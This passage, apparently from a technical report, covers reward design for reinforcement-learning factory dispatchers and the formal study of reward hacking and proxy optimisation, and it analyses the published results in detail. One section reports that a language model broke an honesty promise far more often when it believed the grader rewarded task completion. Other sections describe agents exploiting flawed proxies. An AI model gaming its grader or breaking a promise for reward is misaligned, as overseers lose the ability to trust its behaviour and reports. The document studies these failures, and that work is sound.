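This might be one reason why the utilisation ratio did worse than the scheduled-area reward in the benchmark, but the evidence is weak. The figures come from single runs. When Nasuta and colleagues trained an agent on the final reward again with newly tuned settings, it reached 1,132 after the same number of steps, which is better than the 1,147 for the utilisation ratio. The scheduled-area agent did much better than both, at 975, but its simulator differed as well as its reward. It worked in Tassel and colleagues' simulator, which moves forward in time, while the others built their schedules as graphs.

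Nasuta and colleagues also added a curiosity bonus, which rewards the agent for reaching states it predicts badly, and switched it off halfway through training. With the better of two settings, the makespan fell to 1,065 after 4 million steps, compared with 1,120 without the bonus. They expect utilisation rewards to be the better use of limited computing time.

### A distance to the finished state

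*Dynamic Scheduling for Flexible Manufacturing Systems Based on Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines an additive reward with a non-additive one. It models the factory as a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between places. A token might stand for a job waiting to start, a job in process or a free machine, and the positions of all the tokens form the marking $M$. A separate agent controls each production line.

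Their reward has five terms. The first is minus the distance between the current marking and the final one, in which all jobs are done. The second is the change in the makespan of the partial schedule. The agents also pay a fixed penalty $\lambda$ for every step and another for conflicting actions. At the end, they pay the full makespan. For a completed schedule of $N$ steps without conflicts, the total is

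$$-2C_{\max}-\lambda N-\sum_{k=1}^{N}\lVert M_k-M_f\rVert .$$

The makespan counts twice because the second term already sums to $-C_{\max}$ before the final penalty subtracts it again. The distance term does not sum to any quantity that a factory measures. It penalizes every step spent away from the finished state, however long the step takes, so it acts as another per-step penalty that is largest at the start.

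Together with the step penalty, the distance term lets the agents trade makespan against the number of decisions. In one example, each of two lines has five jobs to process and the step penalty is 10. If every job moves from its start place to its end place, the distance falls from 10 to 0. An additional step therefore lowers the reward by 10 to 20 points, as much as 5 to 10 more units of makespan would, so a schedule that saves one step can score higher even if it finishes several units later. Rewarding the reduction in distance at each step would avoid this, since every completed schedule would receive the same total for distance.

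The trade-off in the experiment may have differed from the one in the formula. The trained agents finished in 11 steps with a makespan of 287. The formula gives a total below −680 for that result, but He and colleagues report a return of about −147, so their program probably rescales or discounts some of the terms.

Removing one term at a time, they found that the final makespan penalty mattered most for schedule quality, which they take as confirmation that penalizing total time at the end gives a crucial signal. A change in weighting may also explain the result, because without the final penalty, makespan counts once in the sum instead of twice, while the step and distance terms keep their full weight. Replacing the final penalty with a doubled second term would show whether the penalty's timing or its weight made the difference. Removing the step penalty made training unstable, with episode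 lengths swinging between 12 and 60 steps early on, so a term that distorts the objective may still help learning.

He and colleagues then tested the agents on 20 instances with new orders, cancellations and machine failures. The agents had the shortest average makespan in all 20, about 8% below the shortest-processing-time rule and 11% below first-in-first-out. They beat these simple rules despite the distortion, but might have done better without it.

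### Rewarding only the end, with a curve

A reward that depends only on the final makespan has nothing to add up, but its shape still matters. Samsonov, Kemmerling and colleagues (2021), in *Manufacturing Control in Job Shop Environments with Reinforcement Learning*, argued that intermediate rewards are difficult to define in a way that matches the real objective. They gave the agent a single reward at the end,

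$$r = 1000\times 1.025^{-(C_{\max}-C_{\text{opt}})},$$

where $C_{\text{opt}}$ is the makespan that an optimisation program had found beforehand. An optimal schedule earns 1,000 points, one that is 10 time units longer earns 781, and one that is 28 units longer earns about 501. The steep part of the curve is near the optimum, where Samsonov and colleagues wanted to encourage further improvement.

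On a single instance with fixed processing times, the curve correctly ranks all schedules by makespan. With random breakdowns, maximising the average reward would no longer minimise the average makespan. Suppose one plan always finishes 20 units after the optimum and earns 610. Another finishes at the optimum half the time and 45 units after it otherwise, earning about 665 on average. The second plan is 2.5 units slower on average and much less predictable, but the agent would choose it. A similar effect occurs when one policy handles many instances, because saving a unit on a nearly optimal schedule earns more than saving a unit on a poor one.

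The method also needs a reference solution for every training instance, and the optimisation program took up to 2.2 hours to solve an instance with 15 jobs and 15 machines. $C_{\text{opt}}$ keeps rewards on a common scale across instances, but within a single instance it only multiplies the reward by a constant, so a designer training on just one could replace it with a rough estimate.

Samsonov and colleagues trained on 900 random instances with six jobs and six machines, then tested on 50 new ones. Over ten training runs, 6% of the agent's schedules were optimal, while the shortest- and longest-processing-time rules produced none. Eight of the ten runs were significantly better than the shortest-processing-time rule. The agent's worst schedule was 39% longer than the reference, as was that rule's worst. They did not compare the curve with a plain reward of minus the makespan, so its benefit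 is unknown.

Tassel and colleagues later dropped their scheduled-area reward. In *An End-to-End Reinforcement Learning Approach for Job-Shop Scheduling Problems* (2023), the agent is rewarded only at the end, based on the makespan, and an optimisation program guides the training by completing partial schedules and supplying examples of good decisions. On very large instances, the trained agent found better schedules than fixed priority rules, and better ones than the optimisation program found in the same time. The step-by-step feedback came from example solutions instead of a reward formula, so there were no step rewards that had to add up to the right total.

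## Why pushing a proxy harder can lower the intended result

If a reward adds up exactly to total tardiness, an agent can't improve its reward without reducing tardiness. But many designers reward a proxy, something that only tends to accompany the result they want, such as short queues. They usually have good grounds for choosing it, because the proxy and the result have risen and fallen together in the past. But training changes how the shop runs, and the two may no longer move together afterward.

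Economists know the problem as Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who described it in 1975 in a paper on British monetary policy. The popular version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of exams. Results normally reflect what students know, but students with a strong enough incentive may cheat, which raises the result and not the knowledge. For reinforcement learning, they use the law in a more specific sense. As training on a proxy continues, the true return first rises and then, past some point, falls. (The "true reward" in this literature is a formula for the intended objective. Experimenters have one, and designers usually don't.)

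Reward hacking is the broader term, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides it into two overlapping kinds. In the first, the reward is flawed, and behaviour within the rules scores well without serving the goal, like the endless rework in the earlier example. In the second, the reward may be reasonable, but the agent finds a bug or a missing restriction in the simulator. A designer has to change the reward in the first case and repair the simulator in the second. Neither description specifies how bad the result must be to count as hacking, or what to compare it with, and formal definitions differ on this.

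### A proxy that can never mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare policies in pairs. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the expected returns of a policy under two reward functions. The rewards are hackable if there are two policies with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi'),$$

so that switching from one policy to the other raises one return and lowers the other. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable, and no improvement in the proxy can ever make the true return worse.

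Suppose an agent can run a shop with one of three dispatching policies, A, B and C. The proxy is the number of jobs finished per day, and the intended result is the number finished on time.

| Policy | Jobs finished per day | Jobs finished on time per day |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 90 |
| B | 90 | 85 |
| C | 60 | 40 |
| A on 80% of days, C on the rest | 92 | 80 |

A scores higher than B, and B higher than C, in both columns, so the proxy is unhackable as long as these are the only choices. But if the agent can also choose at random each morning between A and C, switching from B to the mixture in the last row raises the proxy from 90 to 92 and lowers the number of jobs on time from 85 to 80. Ruling out every conflict of this kind would require B to lie on the straight line between C and A, which would mean 77.5 jobs on time.

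Skalse and colleagues proved that this holds in general. Over all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same return. Choosing at random at every decision differs from choosing a policy each morning, so they proved that case separately, but the result is the same. Restricting the policies to those that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or to those that are nearly deterministic, doesn't change the result either.

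For any finite set of policies, there is a nontrivial proxy that is unhackable even though it doesn't rank the policies exactly as the true reward does. Such a proxy gives equal scores to some policies that the true reward ranks differently. For example, if A is the best of three policies, a proxy that gives 1 to A and 0 to B and C ignores the difference between B and C, but it never ranks a worse policy above a better one. A shop with finitely many states and actions has a finite set of deterministic policies. However, PPO and similar algorithms learn a probability for each action, so during training they move through an infinite set of policies, where the stricter result applies.

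Even with finite sets, it can be hard to see which simplifications are safe. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms, and a designer who rewards it equally for each room. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, this proxy causes no conflict, because any two rooms are worth more than any single one. If the third room is worth 3, the proxy still ranks cleaning the first two above cleaning the third alone, although the first two are worth only 2.5 together. A factory that counts finished orders regardless of value has the same problem if one order is worth more than two others together.

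### Why the true return can rise and then fall

Hackability means only that a harmful change exists. To explain when training makes such a change, Karwowski and colleagues describe each policy by its occupancy measure, the expected discounted number of times it takes each action in each state. The return is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. Each reward function therefore corresponds to the direction in the space of occupancy measures in which the return rises fastest.

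The possible occupancy measures form a solid with flat sides, whose corners are deterministic policies. Training often starts from a random policy inside the solid, and the agent moves roughly in the direction of the proxy. As long as this direction is less than 90 degrees from that of the true reward, the true return rises too. Eventually, the agent reaches a side and can't go any further in that direction. It then moves along the side in a direction that still raises the proxy but may lower the true return.

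An invented example of a small shop shows both stages. The dispatcher faces two kinds of decision equally often, and its choices don't affect which comes next. In the first, it can run an urgent order, which gives a proxy reward of 3 and a true reward of 2, or a routine order, which gives 0 for both. In the second, it can start an order that isn't due for weeks or wait. Starting early gives a proxy reward of 1 but a true reward of −1, because the finished parts will sit in storage, and waiting gives 0 for both. If the dispatcher runs the urgent order in a share $x$ of the first kind of decision and starts the early order in a share $y$ of the second, the average proxy return for one decision of each kind is $3x+y$ and the average true return is $2x-y$.

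| Stage | $x$ | $y$ | Proxy | True |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| Agent reaches the side $x=1$ | 1 | 0.67 | 3.67 | 1.33 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 1 | 1 | 4.00 | 1.00 |

The possible policies form a square, and the two rewards are 45 degrees apart. At first, the agent mostly learns to run urgent orders, which raises both returns, and the true return more than doubles. Once the agent always runs urgent orders, it can raise the proxy only by starting more early orders, which lowers the true return by a quarter. The best policy for the factory, with $x=1$ and $y=0$, has a true return of 2.

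The angle between two rewards measures how much they differ as guides to behaviour. It is zero exactly when they rank all policies identically, so adding potential-based shaping to a reward gives a new reward at angle zero from the original. The smaller the angle between the proxy and the true reward, the less likely the true return is to fall as the proxy is optimised harder.

Karwowski and colleagues tested how often pushing a proxy harder eventually lowers the true return in small grids, randomly generated decision problems and branching trees. They drew two rewards at random, took one as the true reward, and blended the two in different proportions to create proxies. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 results. The effect therefore isn't limited to one task, but 19.3% isn't an estimate for factories, because no engineer chose these proxies for their connection to the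 goal.

### When stopping early is safe

If the true return peaks partway through training, the designer could stop there. The difficulty is finding the peak without seeing the true return. Karwowski and colleagues proved that this is possible if the designer knows an upper limit $\theta$ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training should stop before the first step for which

$$\frac{J_1(\pi_{i+1})-J_1(\pi_i)}{\lVert\eta_{i+1}-\eta_i\rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert R_1\rVert .$$

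Here $J_1$ is the proxy return, $\eta_i$ is the occupancy measure at step $i$, and $\lVert R_1\rVert$ is the size of the proxy reward after removing any part that adds the same amount to every policy's return. The left side is the gain in proxy return per unit of change in behaviour. When this ratio gets too small, the next step would lower the return under some true reward within the angle $\theta$ of the proxy.

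In the constructed shop, with distances measured in the square, the right side of the stopping condition is $\sin 45^\circ\times\sqrt{10}\approx2.24$. On the way to the square's side, the proxy gains about 3.16 per unit of distance, so training continues. Along the side it gains only 1, which is below 2.24, so training stops at the peak. A designer who knew that the angle was at most 18 degrees could safely have continued to the end, because no true reward that close to the proxy puts a negative value on early orders.

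But a designer who knows only that the angle is at most 45 degrees has to allow for true rewards on either side of the proxy. Suppose early orders are in fact valuable and the true return is $x+2y$, which is also 45 degrees from the proxy. The rule stops training at the same point, with a true return of 2.33 instead of the 3 the agent would otherwise have reached. In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall, but 10–44% of the reward was lost on average, depending on the environment.

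The guarantee also depends on the real angle being no larger than $\theta$. If it is larger, the true return may fall as much as it would without the rule. The proof that this stopping point is the best in the worst case assumes that the proxy gain per unit of change keeps shrinking during training. If it doesn't, the rule is still safe but may stop too soon. In a real shop, the designer would have to estimate the angle, for example by having experts judge a sample of schedules. The designer would also have to estimate the occupancy measures from many simulated runs. This rule makes most sense where a fall in the true return would be serious and a decent dispatcher is good enough.

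### Staying near a policy that already works

An angle covers every possible policy, including many that no agent will ever reach. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a weaker condition, which considers only the states and actions that occur under a base policy, such as typical human driving. A reward is a correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward over those states and actions. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true return than the base policy.

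Under this definition, a policy is reward hacking only if its true return is lower than the base policy's, so the choice of base policy matters. In the constructed shop, the policy that maximises the proxy has a true return of 1. Choosing at random gives 0.5, so with random choices as the base policy, the trained policy isn't reward hacking, even though the true return has fallen from its peak. Suppose instead that the shop already has a foreman who runs the urgent order 90% of the time and starts early orders 20% of the time. The foreman's true return is 1.6, so with the foreman as the base policy, the same trained policy is reward hacking, even though the correlation between the two rewards is high, at 0.90.

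The correlation stops being a guide because the agent changes how often each situation occurs. Early orders are only a tenth of the foreman's decisions, so the disagreement about them hardly affects the correlation, but they are half of the trained agent's decisions. Laidlaw and colleagues derived a bound on how much harm this can do.

Let $p$ and $t$ be the proxy and true rewards of a single step, shifted and scaled so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy. The proxy then splits into a part that follows the true reward and a remainder $e$ that is uncorrelated with it:

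$$p = r\,t + e, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(e) = 1-r^2.$$

Averaging over the steps of a new policy $\pi$ and solving for the true reward gives $\mathbb{E}_\pi[t]=(\mathbb{E}_\pi[p]-\mathbb{E}_\pi[e])/r$. The unknown is how much of the proxy gain comes from the remainder. Let $w$ be the number of times as often a state and action occur under $\pi$ as under the base policy. Since $e$ averages zero under the base policy, $\mathbb{E}_\pi[e]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[(w-1)e]$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}$, where $\chi^2=\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[(w-1)^2]$ measures how far the new policy has moved from the base. Therefore

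$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[t] \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\mathbb{E}_\pi[p]-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

If the right side of the bound is positive, the new policy is certain to be better than the base policy. The table applies the bound to the foreman's shop, with changes measured in standard deviations of the true reward.

| Policy | $x$ | $y$ | $\chi^2$ | Guaranteed change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
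| Foreman | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always runs the urgent order | 1 | 0.2 | 0.06 | just above 0 | +0.09 |
| Maximises the proxy | 1 | 1 | 2.06 | −0.28 | −0.27 |

A policy that corrects only the foreman's lapses on urgent orders stays close enough to the base policy for the bound to rule out harm. To find such policies, the designer can train the agent on the proxy return minus a penalty of $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$. The theory gives $\lambda=\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the proxy under the base policy, so a better proxy needs a smaller penalty.

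The bound rests on demanding assumptions. The new policy may do only things that the base policy does at least occasionally, since otherwise $w$ is infinite. A fixed priority rule such as earliest due date always makes the same choice in a given situation, so a factory using one as the base policy would have to mix in some random choices. The designer also has to know $r$, which requires measuring the true reward at each step in a sample of the base policy's behaviour. For tardiness, the hourly charge for late jobs could provide that measure, but a goal such as customer loyalty has no obvious value for a single dispatching decision. The sample may also miss rare situations where the two rewards differ widely. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that any better policy exists close to the base policy.

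Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method in simulations including traffic, a pandemic and insulin treatment. They estimated $\chi^2$ with an additional neural network. For comparison, they tested the penalty commonly used in training language models, which compares action probabilities in each state but ignores how often each state occurs. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better.

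| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy with the usual action penalty | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Proxy with the $\chi^2$ penalty | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Optimizing the proxy alone had disastrous results in every environment, while adding the $\chi^2$ penalty produced policies better than the base policy. The action penalty helped little with insulin dosing because a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step takes almost the same actions as the base policy. Those small differences add up, and the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. Similarly, a dispatcher that passed over one type of order slightly more often could let a long queue build up.

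These figures are somewhat optimistic because they use the penalty weight that gave each method the highest true reward. A designer without access to the true reward would have to use the formula for $\lambda$ or guess.

### Nine proxies and more capable agents

The traffic, pandemic and insulin tasks come from earlier experiments in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), which tested whether more capable agents exploit a faulty reward more. The experiments also included the Atari game Riverraid and used nine faulty proxies in all. The size of the neural networks varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000. As the networks got larger, the true reward fell for five of the nine proxies.

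| Fault in the proxy | Example | Proxies | True reward fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weight | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | 4 | 1 |
| Different quantity | Average speed instead of commuting time | 4 | 3 |
| Too narrow a range | Speed measured only near a junction | 1 | 1 |

In four of the five cases, the intended result fell suddenly. In one traffic task, the agent controlled cars joining a motorway, and the proxy was average speed. Agents with small networks learned to merge with little disturbance to other traffic. Agents with networks above a certain size learned to stop their cars on the slip road. This raised the average speed because the many cars already on the motorway never had to slow down, but the people in the stopped cars never got to work. This change would have been hard to predict from the results for the smaller networks.

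Factors other than network size also affected the true reward. In the traffic task, letting the agent control acceleration more finely lowered the true reward while the proxy reward stayed about the same. In Riverraid, the proxy penalized jerky movement too little, and longer training first raised and then lowered the true reward. Pan and colleagues don't count this proxy among the five.

They also checked whether the proxies were simply bad. Over 30 runs of each trained agent, the proxy and true rewards were still positively correlated in most cases, including some where the agent was clearly reward hacking. The constructed shop shows how this can happen. The agent that maximises the proxy takes only two actions, one with a proxy reward of 3 and a true reward of 2, and the other with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of −1. The two rewards have a correlation of 1, yet the agent does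 worse than the foreman. A correlation within one policy's behaviour only compares that policy's better moments with its worse ones, so it can't show whether another policy would be better overall.

Pan and colleagues built all nine proxies to be faulty, so five out of nine isn't an estimate of how often proxies fail in general. Their results also depend on which reward they treated as the true one. In their insulin task, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the true reward was the total cost of treatment, so an agent that protected the patient with more insulin counted as misaligned. Laidlaw and colleagues did roughly the reverse, with health as the true reward and a proxy that prioritized saving money on insulin. A production manager and a finance director could likewise disagree about whether a dispatching agent is misaligned.

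### Language models trained against graders

Developers now train language models with reinforcement learning against graders, automated processes that score the model's answers. A model may learn to do what the developer intended or to do whatever it believes the grader rewards, and these look the same as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To distinguish them, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, trained copies of a model on invented documents that gave opposite accounts of what the grader rewarded. One test forced the model to choose between keeping a promise of honesty and finishing a coding task. A late version of OpenAI's o3, from a training run without safety training, broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they said it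 rewarded honesty. For an earlier version from the same run, the figures were 40% and 24%, so further training had made the model's honesty depend more on what it believed would score well.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the experiment on the open model Olmo 3, before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Researchers are now looking for the conditions that produce it. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The essay *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Højmark and colleagues expect much the same, because working out what the grader rewards is a strategy that scores well in many different tasks.

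### Why many proxies work anyway

The results on hackability can make reward hacking seem more likely than it is. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict. It counts any pair of policies on which two rewards disagree, including policies that are excellent under the true reward and poor under the proxy. An agent is unlikely to come across most of these policies. Their example is that an agent learning to wash dishes won't solve climate change along the way. They noted in 2022 that, with some care, people training language models had usually avoided reward hacking.

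An agent also has to try a behaviour before it can learn to repeat it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a simple formula for this in the training of language models. A behaviour that occurs in a fraction $\pi$ of attempts, and scores better than average by $\bar{A}$, gains weight in each round of training by

$$\Delta\theta = \kappa\eta\cdot\pi\cdot\bar{A},$$

where $\kappa\eta$ is a constant of the training method. With the same advantage, an exploit that appears in one attempt in a thousand therefore gains weight at a hundredth of the rate of one that appears in one attempt in ten. If it never appears, it can't spread at all. The formula also contains a warning, because a rare exploit speeds up as it becomes more common. It could go unnoticed for most of a training run and then take over quickly.

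Many dispatching agents can do little that their designers wouldn't expect. An agent that can only choose between a few priority rules can't hold back a job forever if every rule on the list eventually releases it. Limiting the choices this way also rules out some good schedules, but it is one of the two remedies Skalse and colleagues recommend, along with limiting how hard the agent optimises. The agents in a study by He and colleagues, for example, beat simple dispatching rules despite their distorted reward.

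A proxy that has worked well for one agent has therefore been tested only on the policies that agent could reach. In the motorway task, the same average-speed reward was adequate for a small network and harmful for a larger one. If a factory gives its dispatching agent a larger network, longer training or a new action, such as splitting batches, it should check the proxy against the intended result again, even if the reward has not changed.

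## Rewarding utilisation, waiting time or throughput on the shop floor

Utilisation, waiting time and throughput are convenient proxy rewards for a dispatching agent because most factories already measure them. They also conflict, so improving one can make another worse. When a trained agent does badly on a KPI, the cause may be this conflict, a reward that is a poor proxy for that KPI, or failed training.

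### Why busier machines mean longer queues

Take one machine where jobs arrive at random at an average rate $\lambda$, and where processing times vary at random around an average of $p$. (Both follow the exponential distribution, the usual assumption for a simple queue.) Its utilisation is $u=\lambda p$. If there are $L$ jobs at the machine on average, a new job has to wait $W=Lp$ before its turn. Little's law says that $L=\lambda(W+p)$, which is the same as $L=u(L+1)$. Therefore

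$$\frac{W}{p}=L=\frac{u}{1-u}.$$

At 80% utilisation, the average job waits 4 times the average processing time. At 90% it waits 9 times, and at 95% it waits 19 times. Raising utilisation from 90% to 95% increases output by less than 6% but more than doubles the average wait.

John Kingman's approximation extends this to less random queues by multiplying the wait by $(c_a^2+c_s^2)/2$. Here $c_a$ and $c_s$ are the standard deviations of the times between arrivals and of the processing times, each divided by its mean. Both are 1 in the simple queue. If steadier work halved this factor, the wait at 90% utilisation would fall from 9 to 4.5 processing times. Utilisation and waiting time therefore conflict only when variability is fixed. A dispatcher that wastes less time or smooths the flow of work can improve both.

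The dispatcher must also be able to influence utilisation for it to make sense as a reward. If the order book fixes how many jobs arrive and each job's processing time is fixed, long-run utilisation is fixed too. For a fixed batch in a standard job shop, rewarding machine use is the same as rewarding a short makespan, which is why the scheduled-area reward of Tassel and colleagues works there. The conflict arises when dispatching affects how much work enters the shop.

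Managers faced the general problem of rewarding one behaviour while hoping for another long before it appeared in learning agents. The classic account of it in organisations is Steven Kerr's 1975 article *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*.

### A simulated work centre in a chip factory

*Designing an adaptive production control system using reinforcement learning* (Kuhnle, Kaiser and colleagues, 2020) compares rewards for utilisation and waiting time in a simulation based on one work centre of a real chip factory. The simulated work centre has eight machines in three areas. Orders enter and leave through the same three points. Each order needs one operation, and a single transporter, which carries one order at a time, takes it to a suitable machine and later to an exit. Machines fail at random, and space for waiting orders is limited at both the machines and the entry points.

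The agent controls the transporter. In most experiments it chooses among 12 loading moves, from an entry point to a machine, and 8 unloading moves, from a machine to an exit. It chooses only the route, and a fixed rule picks the order that has waited longest where the route starts. The agent always receives a list of the moves currently possible, and some versions also receive information such as free buffer space, machine failures or waiting times.

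Kuhnle and colleagues tested every design in two scenarios. In scenario 1, the transporter is slow and the buffers are small, so transport is the bottleneck. In scenario 2, the transporter is fast and the buffers are larger, so the machines are the bottleneck.

They used three basic rewards, which the agent receives after each valid move:

| Reward | Formula |
|---|---|
| Flat | $\omega_1$ for loading, $\omega_2$ for unloading |
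| Utilisation | $e^{U/1.5}-1$, where $U$ is the current average utilisation |
| Waiting time | $e^{-0.1W}-0.5$, where $W$ is the waiting time of the order moved |

The utilisation and waiting-time rewards were also multiplied by $\omega_1$ or $\omega_2$, so that loading and unloading counted differently. The discount factor was 0.9, and every setting had three training runs.

The table shows selected results for scenario 1, along with three simple rules. Waiting time is in arbitrary units. The last column, alpha, is a combined measure where lower is better.

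| Reward or rule | Utilisation | Waiting time | Inventory | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, loading only | 66.5% | 139.2 | 18.4 | – |
| Flat, unloading only | 60.3% | 73.4 | 5.7 | – |
| Utilisation | 78.0% | 101.6 | 12.7 | 1.28 |
| Waiting time | 55.7% | 76.0 | 6.9 | 2.45 |
| Utilisation, more inputs | 82.0% | 88.1 | 11.2 | 0.73 |
| Utilisation, unloading weighted 3 to 1 | 77.1% | 69.4 | 4.8 | 0.93 |
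| Waiting time, unloading weighted 3 to 1 | 51.5% | 71.8 | 4.2 | 3.40 |
| Random valid move | 56.5% | 86.5 | 6.1 | 3.74 |
| First in, first out | 69.0% | 81.8 | 6.9 | 1.94 |
| Nearest job first | 81.7% | 92.2 | 12.3 | 0.73 |

The plain utilisation and waiting-time rewards seem to conflict, as expected. The agent rewarded for utilisation reached 78.0% utilisation with a waiting time of 101.6, while the agent rewarded for short waits reached 55.7% utilisation with a waiting time of 76.0.

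Two other rows cast doubt on this reading. An agent that received a flat reward for unloading had a shorter waiting time and higher utilisation than the agent rewarded for short waits. When Kuhnle and colleagues gave an agent with the utilisation reward more information about the work centre, utilisation rose to 82.0% and waiting time fell to 88.1. Since both improved, 78.0% and 101.6 cannot have been the best possible compromise.

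### Why paying for loading fills the buffers

An agent rewarded only for loading kept about three times as much inventory as one rewarded only for unloading (18.4 compared with 5.7). This is surprising at first, because every order needs one loading move and one unloading move, so both agents receive one point per order over a long run.

The difference comes from discounting. Let $N$ be the number of orders that the transporter has taken to a machine and not yet taken to an exit. Loading raises $N$ by one and unloading lowers it by one, so the loading reward equals the unloading reward plus the change in $N$. That change can be split in two:

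$$N(s')-N(s)=\big[\gamma N(s')-N(s)\big]+(1-\gamma)N(s').$$

The part in brackets is potential-based shaping, which does not change the best policy, and the rest is a bonus for inventory. With $\gamma=0.9$, rewarding loading instead of unloading has the same effect as giving the agent an extra 0.1 points at every decision for each order in the machine area, apart from effects at the end of an episode. This is the same error as leaving the discount factor out of a shaping reward. With a discount factor closer to 1, the two flat rewards should lead to more similar behaviour, but Kuhnle and colleagues did not test this.

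They compare switching from rewarding loading to rewarding unloading with switching from push to pull production. In push production, work enters the shop as soon as it can, while in pull production, new work enters as finished work leaves and makes room for it. The effect was weaker in scenario 2, where inventory was 24.4 with the loading reward and 18.9 with the unloading reward.

The inventory figures probably don't include orders still waiting at the entry points. Utilisation was about 10% higher with the loading reward, so throughput should have been about 10% higher too. By Little's law, tripling the inventory should then nearly triple the time orders spend in the work centre, but waiting time only roughly doubled. So the total number of waiting orders probably rose by less than the inventory figures did.

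### When a utilisation reward gives shorter waits

With unloading weighted three to one, the utilisation reward gave the shortest waiting time of any agent or rule in scenario 1, 69.4 compared with 71.8 for the waiting-time reward. It also gave higher utilisation than the waiting-time reward, 77.1% compared with 51.5%.

The difference in waiting time may be due to chance. It is only 2.4 units, the averages come from three runs each, and Kuhnle and colleagues do not report how much the runs varied. With the waiting-time reward, changing only the rule for ending an episode moved the waiting time by up to 11 units. The difference in utilisation is much more convincing. Across all the designs they tested in scenario 1, the 12 agents with a waiting-time reward had utilisations between 48.9% and 58.3%, and the 14 with a utilisation reward had utilisations between 64.4% and 82.0%. So the utilisation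 reward may not be better for waiting time, but the waiting-time reward led to much lower utilisation with no visible improvement in waiting time.

The two agents also had different inputs. Both received almost everything Kuhnle and colleagues could provide, but only the agent with the waiting-time reward received order waiting times. They left these out for the other agent because an earlier agent with a utilisation reward had needed 45 million simulation steps to settle when it received them, compared with 3 to 5 million for similar agents. Although an extra input can slow learning, this one probably wasn't the cause, because adding it to a simpler design with the waiting-time reward had shortened the waiting time from 80.2 to 76.0.

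A more likely cause is the waiting-time formula, which counts only the order that the transporter moves. An order left behind doesn't lower the agent's reward until the agent moves it, and by then moving it earns less than moving a fresh one. Suppose two orders at different machines have waited 1 and 3 time units, and each trip takes 1 unit. If the agent takes the fresher order first, the waits are 1 and 4, and the rewards add up to 0.575. If it takes the older one first, the waits are 3 and 2, and the rewards add up to 0.560. The total wait is 5 units either way, but the agent earns more by leaving the older order until last. Discounting increases the difference. If fresh orders keep arriving elsewhere, the agent may have little reason ever to collect the old one.

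The formula may also fail to reward the agent for shortening waits overall. Kuhnle and colleagues normalise the waiting times before they calculate the reward, separately for orders from entry points and from machines. For the agent's waiting-time input, they subtract the average wait and divide by the standard deviation. If they use the same method for the reward and update the averages during training, an order with an average wait always earns 0.5, even if the average has doubled. The agent would then earn more only for picking orders that have waited less than others.

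The waiting-time reward also does not reward output. The agent receives it per move, however long the move takes, so it loses little reward by making a slow trip. That might explain why utilisation was even lower than with random valid moves. The utilisation reward, by contrast, depends on all eight machines, so a wasted trip reduces it if a machine runs out of work.

This would matter most when transport is the bottleneck, because an empty trip can leave both a machine idle and an order waiting. In scenario 2, where the machines are the bottleneck, the usual trade-off between utilisation and waiting time returned. With the same three-to-one weighting, the utilisation reward gave 84.8% utilisation and a waiting time of 109.5, while the waiting-time reward gave 78.7% and 106.7.

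Combining the two rewards didn't help in scenario 1. Kuhnle and colleagues gave the waiting-time reward a weight of 25%, 50% or 75% and the utilisation reward the rest. Waiting times were 91.4, 91.7 and 97.7 respectively, all longer than the 88.1 with the utilisation reward alone. If there had been a trade-off between the two rewards, waiting times would have fallen as the weight on the waiting-time reward increased. They suggest that the agent could not find the right connection between its inputs and the reward, but say they could not identify the exact reason why the utilisation rewards did better.

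### How the agents compare with simple rules

The nearest-job-first rule sends the transporter to the closest order that is ready to move. In scenario 1, it matched the best agent's alpha of 0.73 with no training. The agent was slightly better on utilisation and waiting time, but agents of this kind needed 20 to 25 million simulation steps, or about a day of computing, to settle. The rule works well because it avoids empty trips, which is what matters when the transporter is slow.

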